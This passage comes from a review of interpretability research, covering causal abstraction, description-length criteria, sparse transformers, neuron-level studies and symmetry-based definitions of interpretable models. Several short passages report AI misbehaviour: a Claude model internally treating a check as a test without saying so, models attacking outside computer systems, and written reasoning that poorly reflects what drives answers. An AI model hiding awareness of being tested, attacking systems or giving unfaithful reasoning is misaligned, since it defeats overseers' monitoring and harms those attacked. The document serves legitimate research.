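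Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. Their first network had three layers and performed the matching task on lists of numbers instead of bits. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers with a flexible nonlinear map, but fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps. Where the network appears to keep its variables therefore depends on the kind of map used. The most flexible map reached over 80% even when the network was untrained, with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step, stayed at around 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for it.

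They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Pythia models | Solve the task after training? | Fit of the algorithm with a nonlinear map |
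|---|---|---|
| 31 and 70 million parameters | no | perfect with random weights, lower after training |
| 160 and 410 million parameters | yes | perfect with random weights, near-perfect after training |

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map made the algorithm fit almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't formally justify the inclination. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

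Testing on new kinds of input gives some protection. The nonlinear maps worked on unseen test sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used a different set of names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the relevant information is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principle for how to do this.

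In compositional interpretability, agreement between a label and a test is therefore weak evidence for the label unless the researcher also limits the translation between them. A flexible enough translation could attach the label "names in the order ABBA" even to a network with random weights.

### Requiring each component to match

One way to make the test stricter is to compare individual parts as well as whole runs. In ordinary causal abstraction, the network and the algorithm must agree on the outcome of each intervention. Lorenz and Tull propose component-level abstraction, in which each box c of the algorithm must also correspond to a particular piece π(c) of the network's diagram, with

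τ ∘ π(c) = c ∘ τ

Different variables can't share neurons. In the small network, the box "does the left pair match?" corresponds to n₁ and n₂, and the box that compares the two pairs corresponds to the second layer. The rival algorithm fails, with or without the spare neurons, because no neurons that influence the answer compare x₁ with x₃.

For causal models, Lorenz and Tull prove that an ordinary abstraction of this non-overlapping type extends to the component level exactly when the grouping of neurons meets a condition on the network's graph. For deterministic models such as neural networks, the condition is that, for each variable Y in the algorithm, every path in the network from another variable's neurons to Y's neurons must pass through the neurons of Y's direct causes. This prevents information from reaching Y by a route that the algorithm leaves out.

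This condition is hard to meet in transformers. The encoder adds each head's output to wires that already carry the words, so information also flows past every head. If an algorithm's answer depends only on a variable that researchers have located in one head, the wires around that head break the condition. The researchers would have to add arrows to the algorithm for everything that bypasses the head, which would make the algorithm more complicated and less useful as an explanation.

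Even component-level abstraction doesn't limit how complicated τ may be. Take an algorithm with a single inner variable, "the final answer", which it computes from the inputs and then outputs. In the small network, assign this variable to the whole first layer, with the translation

τ(n) = 1 − |n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄|

Every condition holds exactly, because τ repeats what the rest of the network does. The first layer's label isn't false, since that layer determines the answer, but the label describes a comparison that the second layer makes.

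Lorenz and Tull also define a distributed version of causal abstraction, in which researchers first rewrite the whole network in new coordinates. The rewritten network must still be a causal model without loops. Maps that treat each layer separately, like those of Sutter and colleagues, appear to meet this requirement because they keep the layers in the same order, so the requirement doesn't remove the dilemma.

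The equations in all these definitions are exact, but trained networks usually satisfy them only approximately. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate versions to future work. They also leave open whether most good abstractions in practice hold at the component level, though they note that the main examples in earlier literature do. Designers can also use the idea in reverse, by training a network to follow a causal model they have chosen.

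### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues approach the problem from the claims that researchers make. They use Pearl's distinction between observing, intervening and asking what would have happened in a particular case, and apply it to language models that refuse harmful requests:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer predicts refusal | People can read off refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
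| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or the change will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful answer, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

Interchange interventions belong in the middle row. They can show that a part is enough to control a behaviour, but other parts of the network may also be able to control it.

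In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. The result depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a strong causal claim, though some researchers may use it loosely. Much of the gap may therefore come from word choice rather than the findings.

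They mainly propose that researchers state when a label is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions rule out rival labellings. Many methods learn new coordinates by checking that these coordinates can reconstruct the network's activity. Any reversible mixture of them can reconstruct it equally well, so a coordinate called "sentiment" in one solution may be a blend of sentiment and topic in another. Preferring sparse coordinates helps, but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

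More varied data can settle the matter. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, no method can separate sentiment from topic. With enough pairs of texts in which the concepts change in different combinations, some methods provably recover each concept, up to the order and scale of the coordinates. This addresses part of the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe, because researchers can look for assumptions that single out one map instead of choosing the map that scores highest. They still have to check that those assumptions hold for their network and data.

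Neel Nanda and colleagues defend a more pragmatic standard, judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success may not last. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on data unlike their training data. But they accept that different uses need different guarantees. A classifier that only has to detect sentiment can work with any linear mixture of the right coordinates. Steering a model towards politeness requires isolating the group of coordinates involved in politeness, and changing a single fact requires identifying each coordinate separately.

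## How to restructure a trained network into simpler parts

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Ward Gauderis, Thomas Dooms and three colleagues propose a way to search for a different diagram of the function a transformer computes. The new diagram would have simpler boxes that are easier to label than the transformer's own.

The plan follows the computer scientist Robert Kowalski, who in 1979 described an algorithm as logic plus control. A programmer can change how a program computes something without changing what it computes, usually to make it faster. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues instead change how a model computes to make it easier to understand.

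### Changing the diagram but not the function

A refinement R replaces each box of a diagram with a smaller diagram of new boxes. It must respect the way boxes combine, and each replacement must compute what the old box computed:

⟦f⟧ = ⟦R(f)⟧′ for every box f

Suppose the bank's single box approves a loan when salary + 2 × capital is at least 55. A refinement can replace it with three boxes: the first doubles the capital, the second adds the salary and the third compares the total with 55. Replacing the three boxes with the single box is an abstraction.

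Trained networks rarely allow an exact refinement that is any simpler. In practice, researchers accept a new diagram D′ if its overall output stays within a tolerance ε of the old one:

d(⟦D⟧, ⟦D′⟧′) ≤ ε

The researchers choose both the measure of difference, d, and the inputs on which to apply it, such as ordinary text or text combined with interventions on the network's activity.

### Labels precise enough to rebuild a part

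To rule out labels as empty as "loan decision", Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues require that someone could rebuild each part from its label. If f* is the function rebuilt from the label on f, then

d(⟦f⟧, f*) ≤ ε for every labelled box f

They call this compositional faithfulness. In the slipperiness model, the box h computes r + 5s, where r is millimetres of rain and s is 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0 otherwise. The label "total moisture" is too vague to recover this function from. The label "rainfall, plus 5 mm if the sprinkler is on" specifies it exactly, and "plus 4.8 mm" would be off by at most 0.2 mm.

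Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues argue that rebuilding every part necessarily rebuilds the whole. This is true when ε is 0. Otherwise, errors can build up, as they do in a long rewrite explanation, so the whole model needs a separate check.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Several faithful explanations may exist, and the proposal is to prefer the shortest. It uses a principle from statistics called minimum description length. The description length L of something is the number of bits needed to send it to a person who already knows the code. For a model, the cost splits in two:

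L(function) = L(explanation) + L(function | explanation)

The last term measures the explanation's unfaithfulness, meaning how much correction it needs to match the function. Researchers first decide how much error they will tolerate, then look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

Nobody can count the bits in a human explanation directly, so Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues limit it from above with two other quantities. Representation complexity is the cost of the diagram D plus the cost of the function in each box:

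L_rep = L(D) + Σ_f L(⟦f⟧)

Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the cost of stating the rule I that translates those functions into human terms. The theorem is that

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

The proof has three steps:

1. **Labels agree with behaviour.** An interpretation requires this, so the explanation of the whole diagram is I(⟦D⟧), the result of applying the rule to the model's function.
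2. **The function and the rule are enough.** Anyone who has both can work out the explanation, so L(I(⟦D⟧)) ≤ L(⟦D⟧) + L_int.
3. **The parts and the wiring are enough for the function.** Anyone who has the diagram and the function in every box can assemble ⟦D⟧, so L(⟦D⟧) ≤ L_rep. Substituting this into step 2 gives the theorem.

Step 2 needs an extra assumption, because L_int only accounts for translating the parts, while the proof applies the rule to the whole function. This works if the meanings of the parts combine into the meaning of the whole, as they do in the stricter, functorial kind of interpretation, which Tull and colleagues chose not to require.

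The limit can also fall while the explanation stays the same length. An exact refinement doesn't change ⟦D⟧, so the same rule still gives the same overall explanation, but the derivation of that explanation from the parts is shorter.

### When a shorter diagram is easier to understand

A refinement is compressive if it doesn't increase L_rep. The new parts might still be harder to understand than the old ones, so the paper adds a parsimony criterion. A compressive refinement from M to M′ gives an explanation at least as concise, by the combined measure, exactly when

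L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

If a new diagram saves 80 bits but its parts take 100 more bits to translate into human terms, the old diagram is better. This criterion follows from rearranging the definition, but it is hard to use because L_int depends on the reader and nobody has a way to measure it.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models people find easier to interpret, such as sparse ones. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion. But this guarantee is built into the code, because whoever writes it must already know which models are easier to interpret.

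They base their view that a usable code exists on a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. The conjecture is roughly that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour, because the regularities it exploits are often ones that people use too. They point out that the theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

### The animal-and-colour classifier

The paper works through one small example, a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. The features arrive on three wires, which carry 8, 24 and 32 numbers:

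```
   animal         colour
     |              |
   +---+        +-------+
   | g |        |   h   |
   +---+        +-------+
     |            |   |
     |   +--------+   |
     |   |            |
   +-------+          |
   |   f   |          |
   +-------+          |
     |   |            |
     8   24           32
```

Box f reduces 32 features to four numbers and sends them to both g and h. Box g turns the four numbers into the animal scores. Box h combines the same four numbers with the other 32 features to give the colour scores. The code uses 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight.

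| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 × 16 = 48 | 4 × 64 = 256 weights, 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| f, g and h | 10 × 16 = 160 | 128 + 8 + 72 = 208 weights, 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| f, g and h′ | 9 × 16 = 144 | 128 + 8 + 64 = 200 weights, 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

In the last row, h′ takes only its own 32 features as input. This removes the wire from f to h and its eight weights, which saves 16 + 64 = 80 bits. Animal and colour now have separate paths, so someone can explain each without mentioning the other.

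The new diagram computes the same function only if the eight weights had no effect. The paper's example assumes they had none because training kept animal and colour separate, although the diagram connected them. Suppose instead that the weights are at most 0.01 in size and that the four numbers from f lie between −1 and 1. Removing the wire then shifts each colour score by at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which a researcher might accept. With weights of 0.5, the shift could reach 2 and change the answer. The code uses the same number of bits for a large weight as for a small one, so the total would be 1,744 bits in every case, and only the tolerance ε prevents researchers from deleting connections that matter.

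Similarly, the one box and the three boxes in the first row can agree only if the last 32 features have no effect on the animal scores.

The same code also favours a diagram that the paper doesn't consider. Since f and g are both linear, one box with 2 × 32 = 64 weights can replace them once h no longer depends on f. That leaves two boxes and five wires, which take 7 × 16 + 128 × 8 = 1,136 bits to encode. But merging f and g removes the four numbers between them. If those numbers had stood for fur, feathers, size and number of legs, a reader would have lost the most informative wires in the model.

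### Five ways to choose the parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* sorts existing methods into five levels, according to how closely the new diagram must follow the original.

| Level and example | What must match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Saliency maps | There is no new diagram | Two networks that compute the same function in different ways get the same explanation |
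| 1. Attention heads | The diagram stays as the engineers drew it | Mechanisms that span several heads or fill part of one |
| 2. Transcoders | Each part, within ε | Patterns spread over several parts |
| 3. Attribution graphs | The whole network, within ε | Which original part does the work |
| 4. Weight-sparse transformers | Nothing, because researchers train a new network | How any existing network works |

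Saliency maps don't show what happens inside the network. Researchers who study attention heads do look inside, and they label the boxes that the architecture already defines.

A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce one part of the original, usually a feed-forward block. It turns that part's input into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and computes the output from them. Attention needs a different design because it mixes information between tokens. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) set out to replace every block of GPT-2 this way, and typically found 10 to 20 active features per token in the part of attention that matches queries with keys.

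An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The features may come from a transcoder that writes to several later layers at once, so they may not correspond to the original boxes.

The classifier shows how matching each part differs from matching the whole. Suppose two of the four numbers from f are always equal, and h gives them weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so deleting both weights changes none of the classifier's outputs. The edited network therefore passes a test of the whole, but it fails a test of each part because the edited h would give a different output from the original h if the two numbers were unequal.

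Even a good set of features needs testing one by one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

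The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five such lookalikes and asked which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when it saw the texts that most strongly activated each feature and the words the feature promoted. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a part's meaning depends on its connections as well as on what activates it.

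### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new transformers on Python code instead of restructuring an existing network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Description length measures how much this simplifies a model. A million weights at 8 bits each take 8 million bits. If only 1,000 are nonzero, each needs 8 bits for its value and about 20 for its position, for a total of about 28,000 bits.

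The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they froze as many neurons and channels as possible at their average activity and kept the smallest circuit that still did the task well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model of similar overall ability (one with mostly nonzero weights). Removing only the circuit from the network severely damaged performance.

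One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early block produces two signals at the opening mark. The first indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it sets the closing mark. Every box has a label, which the researchers checked by intervening on the activity. Some nodes had further meanings on the wider training data.

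Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Extra text should dilute this average, which suggested that the full model would fail on longer lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for this explanation than reproducing known outputs would be.

Gao and colleagues explained only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each circuit. Sparser models were less capable. Larger models were both more capable and easier to read, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

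They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, placing translators between the two models before each attention and feed-forward block. The sparse model then has to match the dense one block by block, so it would explain that model instead of replacing it. They call their results preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the sparse models' nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

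### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition starts from a network that someone has already trained. It writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that few of them matter for any one input. Here is an invented case with four weights:

```
| 3  1 |       | 1  1 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  = 2  | 1  1 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

For the input (1, 1), the second piece gives (0, 0), so the first piece produces the whole output, (4, 4). For (1, −1), only the second piece contributes. Without the split, computing the output for either input involves all four weights.

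Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues cite *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) among the successes in reducing representation complexity. Their formula doesn't fully capture the advantage, because it counts every piece, including those that are idle on a given input, and writing each piece as a column times a row takes eight numbers here instead of four. As with a large decision tree, the full description can be long even when the part used for each input is short. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats a readable set of components for dense weights as something researchers have yet to find.

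Another option is to build networks whose functions are easier to compare. In a tensor-based network, a layer can multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying an activation function. Its output is then a polynomial, and researchers can read the coefficients from the weights. For example, these two calculations look different but have the same coefficients:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

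Replacing the left side with the right is an exact refinement, and checking it requires no data. Writing out the polynomial soon becomes impractical, because each layer doubles its degree and ten layers reach degree 1,024. Researchers therefore calculate with the network as a diagram of tensors. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues point to early results, including Dooms and colleagues' *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2024), as a sign that faithfulness and complexity could be computed efficiently enough in such networks to optimise them automatically. Most existing language models use other activation functions, so the exact method doesn't apply to them directly.

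### Whether compressed parts are understandable

The quotation-mark circuit supports the hope that simple parts are also readable. However, a readable result can come from the method instead of the network. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They cite similar failures in AI research. Feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders (relatives of transcoders that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features) have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the features found in it can't be regularities it uses to solve a task. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

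There is also evidence that some networks need less restructuring than researchers assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is based on the working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its readable parts. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

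Neel Nanda objects, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Rebuilding a part from its label offers a way to settle such disputes, because a label that is too loose will not predict what the neuron does. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a modern language model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and gave it to another model:

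- The descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- For strong activity, they let the second model simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

The second result comes close to measuring compositional faithfulness, and it shows that good descriptions still leave out about a quarter of what matters. Weak activity seems to matter less, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

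A neuron's effect on the output may be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that helps name two unrelated things, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

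If these findings hold up, the engineers' own diagram is a better starting point than people searching for refinements assume. But the findings concern single neurons, so they don't settle Nanda's doubt about what neurons do in combination.

### Whether anyone can find a sparse decomposition

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also need the new diagram to stay small. They rely on a theorem about compositional sparsity. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into a manageable number of steps, each with only a few inputs, and deep networks of reasonable size can approximate that function.

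A network's own arithmetic is already a decomposition of this kind, since each multiplication and addition has two inputs. For a large language model, that means trillions of steps with no individual meaning. The theorem doesn't guarantee a decomposition that is much smaller or that has parts people can name, and it gives no method for finding one.

The sparse structure of a trained network, if it has any, is also hard to see. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference weights, which are connections between features that don't help the model and may even harm it. They can arise because a network has to send many features through a channel with fewer dimensions, which connects unrelated features. Some of these weights are large even though the features they connect are never active together. If researchers could reliably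 identify interference weights, they might be able to delete them and recover a sparse model.

For this purpose, a weight is negligible if it has little effect on the output, whatever its size. This is harder to establish than the example of the classifier's eight small weights suggests. Anthropic's researchers had found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. But a connection that goes unused on ordinary text might still matter on an unusual prompt, including one an attacker designed. Turner and colleagues therefore studied a single-layer transformer, where they could examine individual connections and measure their effects.

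### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years breaking networks into readable parts and describing how the parts work together, the project that Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues formalise. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

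One reason is that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Another is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by its models on outside computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

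Compressive refinement may still be possible despite these decisions, since a team that needs results within 18 months would set aside a slow project even if it expected the project to succeed. But Anthropic had more experience of decomposing large models than almost anyone, so its judgement is a reason to doubt that anyone will fully decompose a leading model soon. Goodfire's researchers are more hopeful because of their work on neurons, though they haven't yet produced a complete account of a large model either.

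One alternative is to translate a network's activity into words without first dividing the network into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in ordinary text and another copy to rebuild the activations from that text. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

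The method resembles compositional faithfulness, since the researchers score a description by how well someone can rebuild the original from it. They apply this test to the values on a wire, whereas Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues apply it to the boxes. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and Lindsey doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An investigator may learn from the descriptions that Claude suspected it was being tested, but not which boxes produced the suspicion, and so has no labelled part to remove or replace.

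## Choosing between this definition and other formal definitions

A hospital buying diagnostic software, or a team building it, may need a criterion for whether a model counts as interpretable. Tull and colleagues' definition records which parts of a model have meanings, but a model drawn as a single box labelled "loan decision" also meets it. The main alternative is stricter and also uses string diagrams.

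### Four symmetries and a reference user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a model interpretable if it satisfies four symmetries. A symmetry is a property that stays the same under some change, as a circle looks the same after a rotation. Whether a model counts as interpretable always depends on a reference user, described by the words that person uses and the kinds of rule they can reason with.

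- **Inference equivariance:** The user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and applying the user's own mental model gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** The model keeps only the information that matters for the task. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs has no need for the exact brightness of one pixel.
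- **Concept-closure invariance:** The model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's words. Translating "black" as "noir" passes because both words pick out the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not.
- **Structural invariance:** The model combines its concepts by a kind of rule the user can follow. If someone can reason only with weighted sums, the model has to be linear.

Inference equivariance is the goal, but it is rarely possible to check directly, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Information invariance lets an analyst replace the picture with a few relevant variables, concept closure expresses those variables in the user's words, and structural invariance lets the user work out the answer from them.

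Tull and colleagues' collection of human-friendly terms also depends on the reader, but it covers only vocabulary. The January paper's reference user also has limits on reasoning, which can exclude models that are too large to follow. Its June successor, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), states explicitly that a rule with a thousand conditions may be well formed even though nobody can process it. The weak point is that someone has to describe the user. The January paper assumes this description is given and doesn't explain how to measure what a real doctor or loan applicant can follow.

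### Why a definition should guide design

Barbiero and colleagues complain that earlier definitions, including Tull and colleagues', provide neither a way to verify that a model is interpretable nor principles for building one. Under their own definition, a designer can use a failed symmetry to work out what to repair. If the model's "round" doesn't match the user's, the designer can train it on human labels for "round". If the user can't follow the final step, the designer can restrict that step to a weighted sum. The complaint fits Tull and colleagues' definition of an interpretation, which includes no training goal, but it is less fair to the rest of their article, where the advice to give location its own wire is specific enough to build from.

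*The Standard Interpretable Model* condenses the theory to three symmetries and describes two ways to enforce them. A designer can add a penalty for violations during training, but the symmetries then hold only approximately and only for inputs like the training data. The designer can instead build the symmetries into the architecture, which makes them hold for every input. The standard example of this second approach is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those alone.

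The paper tests this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts. The pure concept bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, meaning that it predicted text much worse. Adding a residual, an extra path for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. With the residual switched off, the best model was about as poor as the pure bottleneck, so most of its accuracy came from the part that the concepts don't explain. With the residual on, the output can change when no concept does, which violates one of the three symmetries. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design.

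### One classifier, two verdicts

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to check packed pairs of gloves. It receives a photo of each glove, decides whether each is a left-hand glove, and accepts the pair if exactly one is:

```
         accept?
            |
    +---------------+
    |  exactly one  |
    +---------------+
       |         |
     left 1    left 2
       |         |
   +-------+ +-------+
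   | left? | | left? |
   +-------+ +-------+
       |         |
    photo 1   photo 2
```

All five wires and all three boxes have labels, so by Tull and colleagues' definition the interpretation is complete.

Under the symmetry definition, the photos add nothing once the two "left" values are known, so an analyst has only four cases to check. The verdict then depends on the user. Someone who understands "exactly one" can predict every output. Someone who can only weigh up evidence would accept a pair when

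w₁ · left₁ + w₂ · left₂ + b > 0

No weights make this work. Accepting both kinds of proper pair requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Rejecting two right-hand gloves requires b ≤ 0. Therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the second user would also accept two left-hand gloves. The classifier is therefore interpretable for the first user but not for the second. Tull and colleagues' definition gives the same result only if the analyst removes "exactly one" from the terms that the second user understands.

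Changing the classifier produces further disagreements:

| Version of the classifier | Complete interpretation? | Interpretable for someone who understands "exactly one"? |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn, with accurate "left?" boxes | Yes | Yes |
| The "left?" boxes respond to dark backgrounds, which left-hand gloves happened to have in training | Yes, until someone compares the boxes with their labels | No, because the model's "left" isn't the user's |
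| The top box also receives both photos and uses other details in them | Yes, since the extra wires have labels too | No, because the two concepts no longer determine the output |

The symmetry definition is stricter in both altered versions, but it has its own loophole. Suppose the designer names only one concept, "proper pair", and the top box copies it to the output. If the classifier is accurate, the user can predict its answers by looking at the gloves, the concept matches the user's, and no rule is easier to follow than copying. All four symmetries appear to hold, even though a single opaque box does all the classifying. Barbiero and colleagues exclude trivial models whose output copies one of their inputs. Applying the same exclusion to the step from concepts to output would close the loophole.

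Under either definition, the "left?" boxes can be neural networks that nobody understands, as long as their outputs mean what the labels suggest.

### A definition of explanations instead of models

*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) earlier used string diagrams to define explanations. It describes an explainer as a process that takes an input and parameters and returns a prediction and an explanation. The explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language, such as "it flies and is not an animal, so it is a plane", or an assignment of concrete values to the symbols in such sentences.

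This allows comparisons between methods that look different. A saliency map and a LIME bar chart both amount to a list of statements that certain features are relevant, so they can express the same things if they use the same features. But the definition doesn't require an explanation to be true of the model. The glove classifier that relies on dark backgrounds could output "exactly one glove is left-handed", and this would count as an explanation. The theory can sort explanation methods into types, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to trust a model. The paper presenting the theory lists "understandability" among the notions that still need a mathematical definition.

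### Strict tests and graded scores

Most of the networks people want to understand already exist and were not trained to satisfy symmetries. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues argue that strict symmetries naturally guide the design of new models but are difficult to apply to trained ones. They prefer to place all models on a spectrum by description length, with uninterpretable models at one end.

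They also argue that their approach recovers a counterpart to each symmetry. For instance, compressing a diagram removes irrelevant detail, much as information invariance requires. Their counterpart to inference equivariance is the requirement that the meanings of the parts combine into the meaning of the whole. This is less convincing, because a decision tree with 10,000 leaves meets the requirement even though nobody could work through the whole tree.

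Strict tests also don't measure partial progress. In a table of existing methods, *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists transcoders, attribution graphs, causal abstraction and weight-sparse transformers as satisfying none of the three symmetries. It says weight-sparse transformers fail because sparse weights restrict how a network computes but not what its components mean. By this standard, a sparse network with a readable circuit for quotation marks rates no better than an ordinary dense one.

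On the other hand, a graded measure doesn't set a clear threshold for passing. An analyst may learn that one diagram of a lending model is shorter than another, but a regulator needs to know whether either is short enough. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues' tolerance for error provides a threshold for faithfulness, but they set no threshold for complexity.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because *The Standard Interpretable Model* also turns its symmetries into scores and applies them to trained models. One score measures whether the output depends on anything besides the concepts, from 0 (it doesn't) to 1 (the worst possible violation). Scores were above 0.8 when the concepts were the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out before answering, so that reasoning was a poor guide to what determined the answer.

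In another test, on the concept "red", researchers made copies of a picture of a digit in steadily stronger red and asked two vision-language models which of two copies was redder. The models often got the order wrong, and their answers could change when the pictures swapped places. For one model, Moondream2, the researchers then used its own image encoder to match each picture to the most similar of a set of reference pictures already sorted by redness. This recovered the right order every time without retraining. A symmetry thus helped the researchers find a fault in an existing model and a way to repair it, which partly answers Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues.

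A team designing a new model for known users will get the most from the symmetries, because each one specifies what to build. Description length is better suited to comparing possible decompositions of an existing network. Tull and colleagues' definition is the natural choice for someone who wants to know which explanations a diagram can support. It also covers the widest range of models, including quantum ones. The symmetry definition doesn't currently cover those, because it relies on boxes that copy information, which quantum processes lack. A buyer who needs a yes-or-no answer could use the symmetry scores, but would have to name the user and fix the pass marks in advance.

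### From a drawing to working code

Once designers have chosen a criterion, they still have to specify a model that meets it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) adapts the physicist Roger Penrose's notation for tensors. In this notation, a tensor is a circle with one leg for each dimension. Joining two legs contracts the tensors, as joining two wires does in a DisCoCat sentence. Each drawing corresponds directly to code in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library.

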